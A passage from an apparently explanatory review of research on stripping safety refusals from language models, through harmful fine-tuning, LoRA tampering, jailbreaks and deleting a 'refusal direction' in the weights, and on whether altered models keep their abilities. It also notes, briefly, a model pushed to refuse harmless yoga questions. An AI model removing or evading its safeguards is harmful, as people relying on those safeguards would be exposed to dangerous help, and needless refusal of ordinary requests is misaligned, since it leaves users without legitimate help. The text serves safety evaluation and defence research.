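The main experiment tested models only up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than leading models. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran a smaller search, with 30 combinations of settings, on two larger models. After LoRA training on harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 on StrongREJECT, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. With the method that had worked best on small models, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.89.

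So greater size didn't protect against losing refusals. But the account of these runs reports only harmfulness, not the change in MMLU-Pro for either model, so it can't settle whether larger models keep more or less of their ability. Lermen and colleagues' scores for Llama 2 70B are still useful despite their age, as are the GPT-4 results. Both suggest small changes, but each covers a single model and neither study included a harmless control.

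A larger model can score higher without having weaker safeguards. The altered base versions of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B refused at nearly the same rate, but they averaged 0.76 and 0.84. The smaller model scored lower mainly because its answers were vaguer and less convincing.

### Defences that cost more than the attacks

Researchers have tried to build models whose refusals survive fine-tuning. If a defence tied a model's refusals to its general abilities, an attacker could not remove the refusals without making the model useless. Hossain and colleagues' results give little evidence that any current method does this.

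The first tests used the five hardened versions of Llama 3 8B, with the weights that each defence's inventors had published. Only TAR, which simulates tampering during training so that the model learns to resist it, clearly lowered the worst-case score, from 0.88 to 0.76. But TAR's published model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro before anyone attacked it, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

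The limit of a tenth applied to each model's own starting score, so an altered TAR model could count as having kept its ability with a score of about 16%. The claim that all 21 models stayed capable therefore means only that none of the chosen versions lost much of whatever ability it started with.

Hossain and colleagues applied seven published defences to three models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. Four of the defences changed the average harmfulness score after malicious tampering by no more than 0.04 on the two instruction-tuned models. TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one of the three models and did not lower it on the other two. The other two defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, about the level of random guessing. Even so, harmfulness after the attacks stayed at 0.70 or above.

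The defences' designs may not have caused that collapse. CTRL works by rewriting the training data, and when Hossain and colleagues trained a model on the same data without rewriting it, the score dropped just as much. They also used the default settings from each original paper, and several of the defences were designed for weaker attacks. For two of the defences, they therefore tuned the settings and tried an attack with much less training and only 2% harmful examples. One of the two, Booster, then cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, the harmfulness score still reached 0.82 or more with every version, tuned or untuned.

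A defence can help when the attacker's training is limited, as it might be when a provider controls the fine-tuning. But none of the defences tested stopped a determined attacker from getting a model that complied with harmful requests and kept its abilities.

### Removing refusals without training examples

Weight editing removes refusals without giving the model examples to imitate. When a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can compare the activations for prompts the model refuses with those for prompts it answers to estimate a direction in the space of activations that is associated with refusal. They can then subtract that direction while the model runs, or alter the weights so that the model can no longer produce it.

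Deleting a direction uses no training examples, so the target model can't pick up a weak generator model's style or errors. Any loss of ability would have to have another cause, perhaps that the deleted direction also served other functions.

Isaac and Gervais tested the version that acts while the model runs, on the same three Qwen models. They did not study permanent changes to the weights, so their results bear on weight editing only indirectly. After they subtracted a single direction, the models answered 47% of out-of-scope harmful requests, up from 10%, while the general score barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.75. Subtracting a random direction gave a general score of 0.76. A more elaborate version that removed four directions lowered the general score to 0.72 and left harmful compliance at 10%.

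The general scores are too close together to rank these methods, but they show no obvious damage. Results were worse on the security tasks that the models had sometimes refused. In a pilot on a smaller set of prompts, subtracting the refusal direction lowered the security scores of all three Qwen models, in one case from 0.51 to 0.39, and only a fourth, even smaller model improved. In the later test with more prompts, the average rose slightly, from 0.46 to 0.50. Isaac and Gervais also cite earlier work in which such subtraction made some models incoherent, and other work suggesting that the features behind refusal partly overlap with those behind ordinary competence. Removing refusals without weak training data may therefore still reduce a model's abilities, and a general test may not reveal the loss.

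### What multiple-choice scores can miss

Most of the scores above come from multiple-choice tests, which a model might pass even if it could no longer write a sensible paragraph. Some scoring methods don't require the model to write an answer at all. On three of their benchmarks, Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers and counted it as correct if the right answer had the highest probability.

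In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on harmless tasks, without trying to remove their safeguards. The tasks included ARC, a set of school science questions answered with a single letter, and BoolQ, which asks for true or false. Some of the models overlearned the short answer format and often replied to safety questions with a single character.

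The same training appeared to succeed on the benchmark itself. The most accurate version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 78% to 87% on ARC, and the 8-billion one from 86% to 91%. The smallest Llama rose from 19% to 69%. Guessing among four options would earn 25%, so the original model's 19% can't have been a fair measure of its knowledge of science. It probably failed to give answers in the form the scoring program expected, in which case much of the gain came from learning that form.

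The safety grader, Llama Guard, which Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, also wrongly labelled many of the incoherent, single-character answers unsafe. For the same versions of the Qwen models, the share of answers it labelled harmful rose from 27% to 49% at 4 billion parameters and from 7% to 36% at 8 billion. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that this share tended to rise as the answers became less coherent. Fine-tuning had made the models nearly useless for anything but the task they were trained on, but a researcher who saw only the benchmark scores and harmfulness rates would conclude that it had made them more capable and more dangerous.

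Deliberate safeguard removal is unlikely to go wrong in this way, because the training answers are usually paragraphs. Hossain and colleagues checked for the problem by reading ten responses to harmful prompts from each of eight models, before and after LoRA tampering. They classed 12 of the 80 original responses as incoherent, compared with 1 of the 80 from the altered models. A milder form of the problem is still plausible, because a model trained only on short answers may give short answers to everything. A test that asks for one letter wouldn't detect that change.

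Other kinds of test can fill part of this gap. IFEval gives a model 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a required length, and MT-Bench has another model grade its replies in a conversation. In Hossain and colleagues' 48 pairings, changes in the two scores were strongly correlated (0.92).

Large losses on MMLU-Pro usually came with losses on IFEval and MT-Bench, but MMLU-Pro was a much poorer guide to some abilities that matter for misuse. Changes in MMLU-Pro scores were unrelated to changes on LAB-Bench, which tests biology research skills such as designing a protocol or interpreting a figure. Scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, moved in the same direction as MMLU-Pro scores but by less. An altered model whose MMLU-Pro score has dropped noticeably may therefore have kept more of its hazardous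 knowledge than the drop suggests.

Calibration is harder to assess from the published results. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends only on which option the model ranks first, so a model can become far too confident without its score falling. Safeguard removal could plausibly cause such overconfidence, because the training examples teach the model to answer every question directly and seldom show it admitting ignorance. The tests in Hossain and colleagues' toolkit don't measure calibration, although users who can't check the answers would depend on it.

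The toolkit also leaves out long tasks, in which a model works as an agent, using tools and acting on the results over many steps. Small losses can build up in such tasks. Suppose a model completes each step correctly 99% of the time, one mistake ruins the task, and mistakes are independent. It will finish a 50-step task about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). If fine-tuning lowers its reliability at each step to 98%, that rate falls to about 36%. A one-point change on a benchmark is well within the range that these studies treat as no loss. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the true effect may be smaller, unless fine-tuning has also made them worse at noticing.

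## Ability on the tasks a model used to refuse

Most of the tests described so far cover subjects the models never refused. Fewer studies have measured ability on refused tasks, and most of those had to substitute harmless tasks for dangerous ones.

### Why harmful answers are hard to grade

Answers to a request for help with a weapon are hard to grade because, unlike a maths problem, the request usually has no answer key. A person without the right training can't tell a workable answer from a plausible wrong one. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *The Jailbreak Tax* that a language model used as the grader may lack the expertise too. Experts could write an answer key, but publishing it would give everyone the dangerous answers.

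*HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that language models used as graders also tend to overrate responses that agree to help but then offer nothing, such as a promise of a step-by-step guide with no steps. They could easily overrate a model fine-tuned to sound willing.

Even a perfect grade wouldn't show how much ability the model had lost unless researchers also had a helpful-only version to compare it with.

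### Models that refuse maths

Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They started with Llama 3.1 models that answered maths and biology questions normally, taught them to refuse questions on one of those subjects, and then tried to undo the refusals. They used the original models' scores as the baseline for performance without refusals.

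They produced the refusals in three ways:

- **Instructions.** A standing instruction told the model not to answer questions on the subject.
- **Fine-tuning.** They trained the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters on questions paired with refusals. The larger one then refused 95.5% of the problems from GSM8K, the set of grade-school maths problems.
- **Rewording.** They left Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training in place and rewrote maths problems to mention things like bombs or drugs. Claude refused 92.8% of them. To check that the new wording hadn't made the maths harder, the team also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept a problem only if the model solved that version.

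The team then tried eight kinds of jailbreak. A jailbreak is usually a prompt worded to get an answer that the model would normally refuse, but the team also counted fine-tuning as one. They called the share of the original accuracy that a jailbreak destroys the jailbreak tax:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}.$$

BaseUtil is the original model's accuracy. JailUtil is the accuracy after the jailbreak, counting only the questions that the model answered.

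The original 70-billion-parameter Llama solved 93.9% of the GSM8K problems. The most damaging jailbreak, in which a second model kept rewording the request, had a tax of 91% on this test (the paper's abstract gives 92%). The accuracy that remained was therefore

$$0.939 \times (1 - 0.91) \approx 0.08.$$

When the model answered, it was right only about 8% of the time. A researcher who counted only refusals would have recorded all of its answers, right or wrong, as successes.

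Wrong answers can also look convincing. In one example, a model correctly solved a harmless version of a pay-comparison problem, getting 20 kilograms of goods. After a jailbreak, it gave detailed reasoning for the drug-trafficking version but credited some pay rises to the wrong shipments and got 7 kilograms. A grader who checked only whether the answer was specific and convincing might well have given it high marks.

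The same percentage tax represents more damage in biology than in maths, because a model can guess answers to the four-option biology questions. A model that knew no biology could still get about 25% of them right. The 70-billion-parameter Llama originally scored 79.2%, so losing all its knowledge would give a tax of only about 68%. On GSM8K, where the model has to produce a number, losing all its maths ability would give a tax close to 100%.

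The formula also leaves out questions that the model still refuses. In one experiment, one of the prompting attacks got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions. If the answered questions were the easier ones, the formula would underestimate the tax.

### How much accuracy fine-tuning recovered

Fine-tuning largely preserved the models' accuracy in both subjects. When the refusals came from an instruction, a simple instruction cancelling it did not reduce accuracy. So the models still had the ability, and the large losses in accuracy came from particular jailbreaks.

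Nikolić and colleagues also checked whether teaching the models to refuse had harmed their other abilities. A Llama model trained to refuse maths scored 84.6% on social science and humanities questions from MMLU, compared with 83.6% before the training. One trained to refuse biology scored 87.0% on easy competition maths, compared with 88.5% before. They considered neither difference significant.

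A fine-tuned model receives the question exactly as the user wrote it, whereas a jailbreak that rewords the request may lose information or put the question inside a long story that has nothing to do with the maths. This advantage probably explains much of the difference, although the team didn't isolate the cause.

Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax was no lower for larger models. But in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic found that the average tax of prompting attacks fell from 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort.

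The fine-tuning result is good evidence for the third claim, that an altered model performs as well on refused tasks as it would have if it had never learned to refuse. But it doesn't test the fourth claim, that a weaker model is good enough to write the training data, because the team fine-tuned on legitimate question-and-answer pairs on the refused subject. In the beekeeping example, this would mean training on a few thousand good answers about bees. Good examples might even repair damage that the fine-tuning would otherwise have caused.

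The refusals may also have been easier to undo than a commercial model's. The models had learned them in a short round of fine-tuning or had simply been instructed to refuse, while commercial safety training is much more extensive. Claude's refusals did come from such training, and jailbreaks cut its accuracy on the reworded maths problems by up to 26%, but the team didn't fine-tune Claude.

A small change to Nikolić and colleagues' experiment would test the fourth claim directly without involving anything dangerous, but they didn't try it. Researchers could teach a strong model to refuse maths, fine-tune it on a much weaker model's solutions, including the wrong ones, and see whether its score returned to 93.9% or ended up closer to the weaker model's.

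### Combining willingness with knowledge

Maths problems can't show whether an altered model knows anything dangerous. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, approached this by measuring willingness and knowledge separately and multiplying them:

$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{compliance rate} \times \text{accuracy}.$$

The compliance rate is the share of dangerous open-ended requests that the model answers. A language model wrote the 1,111 requests, which cover biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and the StrongREJECT grader identified refusals. Accuracy is the model's score on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The safety gap is the difference in the product of compliance rate and accuracy before and after the safeguards are removed.

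The team, from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They removed refusals by fine-tuning them on 51 harmful examples. The table gives the Llama results for biology. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Llama model | Accuracy, before → after | Compliance, before → after | Product, before → after | Safety gap |
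|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 1B | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.02 → 0.58 | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3.2 3B | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.03 → 0.70 | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 3.1 8B | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 3.3 70B | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.18 → 0.78 | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 3.1 405B | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.03 → 0.80 | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |

The fine-tuning barely changed the accuracy of any Llama model. Only the smallest Qwen model lost noticeable accuracy, falling from 51% to 45%. The safety gap tended to grow with model size, so looking only at the original models would miss more of the danger as models got larger.

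Among the fine-tuned Llama models, the product of accuracy and compliance roughly doubled from the smallest model to the largest. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 1.5 and compliance by about 1.4, so compliance contributed nearly as much to the growth as accuracy did. Llama 3.3 70B has a smaller gap than the 8-billion-parameter model because it already answered 18% of the dangerous requests before fine-tuning.

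The Qwen results show this effect more clearly. The smallest original Qwen model answered 74% of the biology requests, and fine-tuning lowered this to 51%, for a safety gap of about −0.15. Fine-tuning raised the 72-billion-parameter version's rate from 21% to 92%, for a gap of 0.60. Between the versions with 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, more than half of the growth in the gap came from the larger original model refusing more. The gap measures how much the safeguards were holding back, so a highly capable model that refused nothing would have a gap of zero. The product after removal is a better guide to how dangerous the altered model is.

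Even that product is only a rough guide. A model that knew nothing but answered everything would score 0.25, because a quarter of its guesses on WMDP would be right. More importantly, the original models would answer most WMDP questions, so the questions test ordinary tasks in a dangerous field. Multiplying the two scores assumes that a model that picks the right option on them can also write a correct answer to a dangerous request. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledged that their measure would be too high if models were worse at answering dangerous questions.

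Such a loss is hard to see in their accuracy measurements because the model never has to write anything. Like Yang and colleagues, they counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. This works even when the model is about to refuse, so it helps separate a model's knowledge from its tendency to refuse.

### Written answers after fine-tuning and weight editing

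Dombrowski and colleagues also had the models answer 100 harmless trivia questions and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to rate the responses. The ratings showed a loss that the WMDP scores had not. The table gives the ratings for some of the models, including copies that they fine-tuned on 1,000 examples with safe responses and copies whose refusals they removed by weight editing.

| Model | Original | After 51 harmful examples | After 1,000 safe examples | After weight editing |
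|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.89 | not available |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Dombrowski and colleagues write that models typically lose 10 to 30 points from fine-tuning. In their full results the losses are somewhat smaller, at 5 to 23 points across all the fine-tuned models. Larger Llama models generally lost less from harmful fine-tuning, with a loss of 22 points for the smallest and 5 for the largest.

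Losing the refusals probably didn't cause the lower ratings. Fine-tuning on safe examples lowered them too, in some cases by more than fine-tuning on harmful ones. This isn't a perfect control, because it also removed many refusals. Llama 3.1 8B answered 86% of the dangerous biology requests afterward. But weight editing is a good test. It made the same model answer 98% of those requests, compared with 73% after harmful fine-tuning, and lowered its trivia rating by only one point. Eight of the nine edited models stayed within two points of their original rating, and the other lost five.

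The training examples may partly explain why the compliant models' answers got worse. Dombrowski and colleagues described the responses in their harmful set as high-quality, but the three samples they published consist mostly of an agreement to help and requests for more details. They contain very little information for a model to learn, which makes it more likely that the compliant models were drawing on what they already knew. A model that had learned to ask questions first would give less useful answers to trivia questions. It might also be scored as complying with a dangerous request when it had only offered to help.

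The trivia ratings don't measure knowledge either. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), a short account by the same team, describes the quality score as independent of truthfulness. A model could therefore get a lower rating for clumsier writing even if its facts were unchanged. But writing style matters to someone who needs usable instructions, and the WMDP scores did not show that it had worsened.

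Weight editing may have done so well partly because the team looked for a direction whose removal reduced refusals without changing the model's responses to harmless prompts. They couldn't find one for the smallest Qwen model, and they had no edited version of Llama 405B good enough to report.

Evidence from other studies of weight editing is mixed. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) includes MMLU scores for six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Four scores rose slightly after editing, and the largest fall was 2.1 points, from 74.7% to 72.6% for Qwen3-32B. But the test allowed only four tokens per answer, so the models couldn't write out their reasoning.

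*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) used harder tests on four models that write out long reasoning before answering. The edited models generally did worse on competition maths, graduate-level science questions and difficult reasoning puzzles. The paper suggests that the direction associated with refusal partly overlaps with general ability in these models. So although weight editing preserves the quality of short answers, it may not preserve the quality of the long reasoning that current models depend on.

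### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing. They distinguished between removing the model's refusals and training it to be better at dangerous tasks.

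For the first, they used reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and with some adjustments to the training, the model kept its ability on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This is stronger evidence than most earlier results, because GPQA is a hard test and gpt-oss was much more capable than Llama 2 or GPT-4. But the model learned from rewards for its own answers, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model imitates a weaker one.

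OpenAI trained the model further on biology, with access to a web browser, and separately on computer security challenges. It used four internal biology tests. The original model refused a substantial share of the questions in only one, a set of long-form questions about biological threats. Specialists helped write detailed marking guides for these questions, which OpenAI could use without publishing. The original model scored zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned model scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%.

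The study by Wallace and colleagues is the closest published research comes to a before-and-after test on tasks a model actually refused. They attributed most of the improvement across the biology tests to the model's access to a browser and the removal of its refusals, which suggests that it already had much of the relevant knowledge. The model still did worse than human experts on tests that required finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

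By contrast, gpt-oss never refused the security tests, so any gain had to come from teaching it rather than from removing refusals. Even OpenAI's own training methods raised the score on professional-level challenges only slightly, by an amount that could be chance. Other approaches added no more than four percentage points. In simulated networks where the model had to carry out a whole chain of steps, every version scored 0% without hints. Unlocking what a model already knows seems much easier than teaching it something new, at least for a model that has already had extensive training.

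Wallace and colleagues compared fine-tuned gpt-oss on biology with a helpful-only version of o3, then one of OpenAI's most capable models. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of the internal biology tests and lower on the others. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two models scored about the same on average, and gpt-oss scored 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

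The comparison may understate the ability of other open-weight models. The team didn't fine-tune them, and relied on jailbreaks and repeated attempts when they refused the long-form biology questions. Nikolić and colleagues showed that some jailbreaks greatly reduce a model's accuracy. If that happened here, gpt-oss added even less to what was already available than the scores suggest.

The team also considered whether gpt-oss had less biological knowledge to unlock. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material from the model's pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of some other biology text. The team gave the same anti-refusal training to o4-mini, which has similar general ability but was trained without that halving. The two models did about equally well on biology, so the halving seems to have had little effect.

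According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even after adversarial fine-tuning, the model didn't reach the level OpenAI calls High. For biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. Wallace and colleagues cautioned that their training data were limited and that a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of the model.

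### Newer models and helpful-only comparisons

Newer open-weight models have more ability to unlock. In July 2026, the British and American government institutes that test AI models published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test was a simulated attack on a company network, with later steps requiring more specialist knowledge. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. The best earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2, averaged step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5.

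These scores can't be compared directly with the zeros for gpt-oss, because the simulated networks were different. They also don't measure whether removing Kimi K3's safeguards changed its abilities. But they make OpenAI's 2025 results a poor guide to what an altered open-weight model could do now. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends worst-case testing after adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before any open-weight release.

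Some newer reports measure only whether a model refuses. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models on dangerous biology requests, and the share of requests answered varied by more than 90 percentage points between models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used the same benchmark on 13 models. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused the most dangerous requests (77.1%), followed by Beam itself (64.6%) and gpt-oss-120b (61.3%). The other ten models each refused 35.9% or fewer.

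Those ten models often don't refuse dangerous requests, so researchers could measure their ability on many of these requests before fine-tuning, then check whether fine-tuning made the answers worse. This would leave out the requests the models refuse, which may well be the most dangerous ones.

A helpful-only version of the same model would fill that gap. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with the helpful-only o3, but the two models have different abilities, so the comparison doesn't show how much removing the safeguards reduced gpt-oss's abilities. Nikolić and colleagues urged developers to give researchers access to helpful-only versions of their models, and suggested computer security as a suitable subject because a program can check whether an attack worked.

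## Why a few mediocre examples can switch off refusal

The 340 examples that removed GPT-4's refusals came to fewer than 90,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel. That is far too little text to teach a model chemistry or programming. The usual explanation, called the elicitation account, is that GPT-4 could already write the answers and fine-tuning changed only whether it gave them. If this is right, a weaker model may be good enough to write the examples, because they only have to show a consistent pattern of answering.

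### How much a thousand examples can teach

The account draws on the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). According to this hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and the later training that turns it into an assistant mostly teaches style and format. To test this, the team fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model that had only been pretrained, using 1,000 prompts with good answers. Three-quarters of these examples came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the team wrote most of the rest.

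Crowd workers then judged the model's answers to 300 new prompts at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, in 58%. Adding 30 example conversations to the training set cut the model's failures in longer chats from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46 turns.

Refusal seemed to need few examples too. Only 13 of the 1,000 showed the assistant refusing all or part of a harmful request, yet the model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts. It did worse when the malicious intent was only implied. If 13 examples can give a model a rough tendency to refuse, it is less surprising that about 30 could remove that tendency from GPT-4, even though OpenAI's refusal training was far more thorough.

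But *LIMA* is weak evidence that mediocre examples are good enough. Zhou and colleagues chose their examples with great care, and their model beat a copy of the same Llama trained on 52,000 machine-written ones. They also trained two copies of a smaller model, one on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers filtered for quality and style and the other on 2,000 unfiltered answers. ChatGPT graded both for helpfulness on a six-point scale, and the copy trained on filtered answers scored half a point higher. Increasing the number of examples up to 16-fold made no difference. So even if a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the quality of a small training set can affect its answers.

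That result may not carry over fully to safeguard removal. The Llama model had to learn how to be an assistant from its 1,000 examples, so it had no better standard for a good answer than those examples. A target model like GPT-4 has already been trained as an assistant.

Critics have also questioned whether fine-tuning teaches only style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), 1,000 examples of a particular task, such as grade-school maths, improved Llama 3 8B on that task far more than the 1,000 general examples from *LIMA* did. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to settle the dispute by measuring how much information a model needs in order to do a task well. For a model with weights *θ*, they defined the complexity of a task *T* at a score of *δ* as

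$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

the length of the shortest program *P* that reaches that score when it can use the model. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or a small set of extra weights, all compressed.

None of the three pretrained models tested solved more than 29.6% of the GSM8K maths problems without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right, since a tiny amount of information unlocks most of the ability, but the last part may take much more.

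Models that had already been trained as assistants needed even less information. Beyond about 10,000 bits, more information barely changed their scores. This may be partly because their training had included the practice data for these tests. The experiments didn't involve refusals, but a safety-trained model is an assistant of this kind, so very little information plausibly separates it from a version that answers instead of refusing.

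### A toy model of refusal

A simple model can illustrate why flawed answers might still do the job. It is not a description of how any real system works. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability *r*. Otherwise it draws an answer *y* to the prompt *x* from its own distribution, *q*(*y* | *x*), which reflects what it learned in pretraining. The log-likelihood of one training example, the quantity that fine-tuning tries to raise, is then

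$$\log P(y \mid x) = \log(1-r) + \log q(y \mid x).$$

The first term is the same for every example, however good or bad the answer is, and every example lowers *r*. The second term depends on the answer's content, and its direction varies between examples. One answer is too formal and the next too chatty, or one overstates a quantity and another understates it.

Suppose each example pushes *r* in the same direction with a force of 1. In any one respect, its content also pushes *q* with a force of 1, but that push is equally likely to go either way. If these errors in content are independent, they partly cancel. After *n* examples, the total push on *r* is *n*, but the net push on *q* is typically only about √*n*. For Zhan and colleagues' 340 examples, the pushes are 340 on *r* and about 18 on *q*. For their smallest training set, of roughly 30 examples, they are about 30 and 5.

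Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, developed a more general theory of the difference between eliciting an ability and teaching one. They measure what a model has learned by comparing how badly it predicted each training answer before training on it with how badly the finished model predicts new answers of the same kind:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right].$$

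Here *ℓ* is the error on example *i* just before the model trains on it, and *L*<sub>test</sub> is the finished model's average error on new examples. If the training answers are random, this sum is zero on average. The model may memorise them, but it learns nothing that helps with new prompts.

A single example can greatly narrow down which rule a learner should follow. Suppose a learner is choosing among 1,024 equally likely rules, and an example fits only one of them. That example removes 10 bits of uncertainty about the rule, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, even if its answer is only yes or no. Donoway and colleagues use this to explain how a few examples can bring out an ability that a model already has. A model choosing between answering and refusing has only two rules to consider. The researchers' toy cases assume an ideal learner, though, and a real network needs more than one example.

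### Refusal in the first few words

The toy model assumes that refusal training leaves *q* roughly unchanged. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found evidence for this in two small open-weight models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They gave the safety-trained and pretrained-only versions of each model the same harmful answers and measured how much the two versions' next-token predictions differed at each position.

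The predictions differed a lot over the first few tokens and much less after that. Refusal training made the models unlikely to begin a harmful answer but did little to change how they would continue one. The safety-trained Llama began 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

Those opening words strongly affect whether the rest of the response is harmful. The pretrained Llama, which had never learned to refuse, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues made its responses begin with an apology and a refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%. People who write "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom go on to help, so a model learns from ordinary text to continue such a sentence harmlessly.

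They then fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama on 100 harmful examples. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most for the first tokens. It had given those openings very low probabilities, so the examples had the strongest effect there, as *r* does in the toy model.

To test whether those early changes mattered, Qi and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for changing the model's predictions, much stronger for the first five tokens than for later ones. With the penalty, Llama's rate of harmful answers was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Gemma's was 1.9%, compared with 81.6%. Both models still learned three harmless tasks about as well as usual, except that Llama scored about four points lower on maths. This is better evidence than the measurements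 alone, because blocking most of the change in the first few tokens also prevented most of the loss of refusals.

Shallow training can't be the whole explanation, however. The team also trained a version of Llama to return to a refusal even after a harmful answer had begun. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, this version continued harmfully 2.8% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the original. Yet fine-tuning on harmful examples could still remove the retrained version's refusals. This is compatible with the elicitation account, which requires only that refusals be easier to change than the abilities they hold back.

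How far into an answer refusal persists also depends on the training method. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), changing the training order made models suppress unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signs of recognising harm grow stronger as a harmful answer goes on. A model may therefore keep writing an answer that it internally represents as harmful, so recognising harm and declining to help are at least partly separate.

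### A direction for refusal

Editing a model's weights is another way to test whether refusal can be separated from ability. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found one direction in the activations that controlled refusal. Deleting it made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B said it couldn't list three benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous.

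They then edited the weights to delete the direction permanently and tested the models' general abilities. The table gives the change in each score, in percentage points, for the largest model of each family.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
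| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

On the first three tests, the 15 changes average almost exactly zero. No generator model was involved, so these results suggest that losing refusals does not in itself make a model worse at general knowledge, science or maths.

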